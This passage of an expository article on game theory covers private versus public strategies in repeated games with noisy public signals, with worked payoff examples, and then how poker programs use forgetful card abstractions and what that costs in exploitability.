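If Bob acted on his belief alone, he would have to use the same probabilities in both cases. Keeping would then be strictly better for Alice with at least one of the two signs, so she would no longer randomise as the equilibrium requires. No one yet knows whether some other summary based on strategies avoids such failures. In *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023) compress both private and common information and then work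 backwards through the game. This method gives an equilibrium only if every step has a solution.

### Public signals and a player's own past actions

In many repeated games, the only private information is what each player did. Two business partners, for example, may see the firm's monthly profit but not each other's effort. Profit is a noisy public signal, since it can be low even when both work hard. A public strategy depends only on past public signals, while a private strategy also depends on the player's own past actions.

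A player using a pure strategy doesn't need to record its own past actions, because it can work them out from the signals. Wherever the strategy refers to a past action, the player can substitute the action that the strategy prescribed. The result is a public strategy, which depends only on the signals. It differs from the original only after the player has departed from its own plan, so the two are equivalent. With two actions and two signals, dropping the actions reduces the number of possible records after ten periods from 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

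An equilibrium must also specify play after a deviation, which requires an extra condition. In *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001) study games in which players act, see a public signal and act once more. They prove that if every signal is possible after every combination of actions, any sequential equilibrium with pure first-period choices has the same outcome as one in public strategies.

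Without that condition, players can learn from a signal that someone deviated but not who. In one example, three players are supposed to cooperate, and afterwards they learn only how many did. If player 3 cheats, players 1 and 2 each remember cooperating and suspect the other. Each then responds to what it wrongly expects the other to do, and together their responses lower player 3's payoff enough to make cheating unprofitable. Cheating gains player 3 nine units, and punishment through public strategies could take away less than four of them.

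A player who randomises cannot reconstruct its past actions from the public signals, and its own action may change what a signal means. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, show that players who condition on their own past actions as well as the public signals can sometimes reach more efficient equilibria than public strategies allow. In their equilibrium for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's strategy switches between two states, and a player's best strategy does not depend on the other's state.

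The result bears on a problem that Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) described in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*. In their partnership game, all equilibria stay a fixed distance below full efficiency, however little the partners discount the future. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, studied a similar game with finitely many actions and found a private strategy that does better than the best symmetric equilibrium in public strategies.

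### A signal that only one player can read

A two-period example from Mailath and colleagues shows how a player's own action can make a signal useful. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | a | b | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 11, 0 | 11, 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

If the players meet once, the only equilibrium is for player 1 to mix equally between A and B and player 2 to mix equally between a and b, which gives each an expected payoff of 3. Both would prefer C with X or Y, but player 1 would then switch to B to gain one more unit.

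Now the players play the game twice. Between the two periods, a lamp shows both of them "X" or "Y". If player 1 chose B and player 2 chose X or Y, the lamp shows player 2's choice. Otherwise, it shows each letter with probability 1/2. With public strategies, the players must play the one-shot equilibrium in the second period whatever the lamp shows. Their first-period choices therefore don't affect second-period play, so they play the one-shot equilibrium in the first period too and earn 3 + 3 = 6 each.

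The following private strategies earn them 13 each:

1. In the first period, player 1 chooses C, and player 2 chooses X or Y with equal probability.
2. In the second period, player 2 chooses b if the lamp matches its earlier choice and a if it does not. Player 1 mixes equally between A and B.

If player 1 keeps to this, the lamp matches half the time, so player 2 chooses a and b equally often and both players expect 3 in the second period. If player 1 cheats with B, it earns 11 instead of 10, but the lamp is then certain to match. Player 2 therefore chooses b, and player 1 can earn at most 1 in the second period, for a total of 12.

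The lamp shows X and Y equally often whether or not player 1 cheats, so it is evidence of cheating only when combined with player 2's own choice. Even then, player 2 does not detect the cheating, because the lamp often matches that choice in honest play too.

### How much depends on indifference

Player 2 follows the rule in this example only because a and b are worth exactly the same to it. Mailath and colleagues prove that after almost any small change to both the payoffs and the signal probabilities, the only sequential equilibrium is the one-shot equilibrium played twice.

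Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, turns this fragility into a general objection by adding a small private element to every player's payoffs, such as a passing taste for one action. If player 2 slightly prefers *a*, they will choose it whether or not the lamp matches. Barton proves that players with such tastes do not act on private information that affects neither their own payoffs nor their beliefs about what the others will do.

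The objection applies to equilibria like Kandori and Obara's, in which a player need not consider what the other remembers. Barton shows that when players have private tastes, equilibria with this property in every period reduce to playing a one-shot equilibrium each period. Similar behaviour may still occur in nearby equilibria, but the players would then have to form beliefs about each other's records.

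A stronger reason for a player to remember their own past action is that doing so can raise the average payoff. In another game from Mailath and colleagues, two players each choose one of three numbers. Both get nothing if they choose the same number, and otherwise one gets 2 and the other gets 1. In the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, both choose uniformly at random, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose that after one round a public signal rules out that the two numbers were equal. Both players can then repeat their numbers, which guarantees that they differ again and raises the average payoff to 3/2.

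Other signals rule out other combinations, and the players adjust their numbers accordingly. Over two rounds each earns an average of 2½, compared with 2 in public strategies. No player is indifferent in the second round. A player who chose 1 knows that the other chose 2 or 3, and expects 3/2 from repeating 1 but at most 1 from switching, so a slight preference for another number would not change the player's choice.

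### Poker programs that forget on purpose

Some games are too large even after a program has dropped everything that is safe to drop. In hold'em, a program loses nothing by treating hands as identical when they differ only by a consistent exchange of suits, and this reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169. But by the last betting round, there are still more than 2.4 billion classes of private and public cards.

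Poker programs therefore use abstractions, simplified games in which hands of similar strength count as the same hand. Many abstractions also discard information about how a hand was classified in earlier rounds. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* that the leading method of this kind was a component of the poker programs DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus.

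Forgetting frees memory for finer distinctions in the current round. Suppose a program can store 10,000 classes in the fourth round. If it remembers the class from every round, it can use only ten classes per round, because 10⁴ = 10,000. If it forgets the earlier classes, it can sort the current hands into 10,000 classes.

The drawback of forgetting is easiest to see in Leduc hold'em, which has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player gets one private card, and a public card appears before the second betting round. A player whose private card matches the public card wins. Otherwise, the higher private card wins. A player with a Queen when the public card is a King beats two of the four cards the opponent may hold, ties with one and loses to one. The same is true of a player with a King when the public card is a Queen, so a forgetful abstraction puts both hands in one class.

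If the opponent's earlier bets suggest a King, the player with the Queen is probably losing and the player with the King is probably tied. The class does not predict the opponent's hand as well as the full record does, so it fails the second condition for unilateral sufficiency. Forgetting reduces the nine combinations of private and public cards to three classes, compared with seven if the player also remembered the first-round class.

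Fu and colleagues counted the classes of hands that a forgetful grouping produces in limit hold'em. In the last round, the grouping puts two hands in the same class if they have the same chances of winning, tying and losing across all possible opposing hands. In earlier rounds, it groups hands that have the same chances of moving into each class of the next round. They prove that several standard methods can never distinguish more hands than this grouping does.

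| Betting round | Suits exchanged only | Forgetting earlier classes | Remembering earlier classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| Fourth | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

The forgetful count falls sharply in the last round because no cards remain to come. Each hand is then compared only with the 990 possible opposing hands, and very many hands have the same numbers of wins, ties and losses against them.

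Forgetting also removes the program's guarantees. The simplified game lacks perfect recall, so it may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, and the usual regret bound for CFR no longer applies. If a player's abstraction preserves perfect recall and the opponent uses no abstraction, splitting the player's classes further cannot make its equilibrium strategy more exploitable in the real game, because the player keeps all its old strategies and gains some new ones. Fu and colleagues state this result only for perfect recall. Even with perfect recall, it can fail when both players use abstractions, because each then prepares for an opponent simpler than the real one.

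Fu and colleagues measured the loss in a smaller game with 40 cards, one private card per player and three betting rounds. In the last round, treating hands that differ only by an exchange of suits as the same leaves 62,020 classes. The remembering abstraction distinguishes 51,228 of these and the forgetful one 3,957. They solved each simplified game with CFR and measured how exploitable the resulting strategies were in the unsimplified game. The forgetful abstraction was clearly more exploitable, while the remembering one came close to the lossless version, whether one player or both used the abstraction. Two standard forgetful methods, limited to a tenth as many classes in the later rounds, did even worse.

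The remembering abstraction had about 13 times as many last-round classes as the forgetful one, so the experiment does not compare them at equal memory. It shows that forgetting limits how good a strategy can become, even when the program has memory to spare. Forgetting might still be better for programs with little memory. Testing that would require a method that keeps information from earlier rounds and can also reduce its classes to a chosen number, which Fu and colleagues leave to future work.
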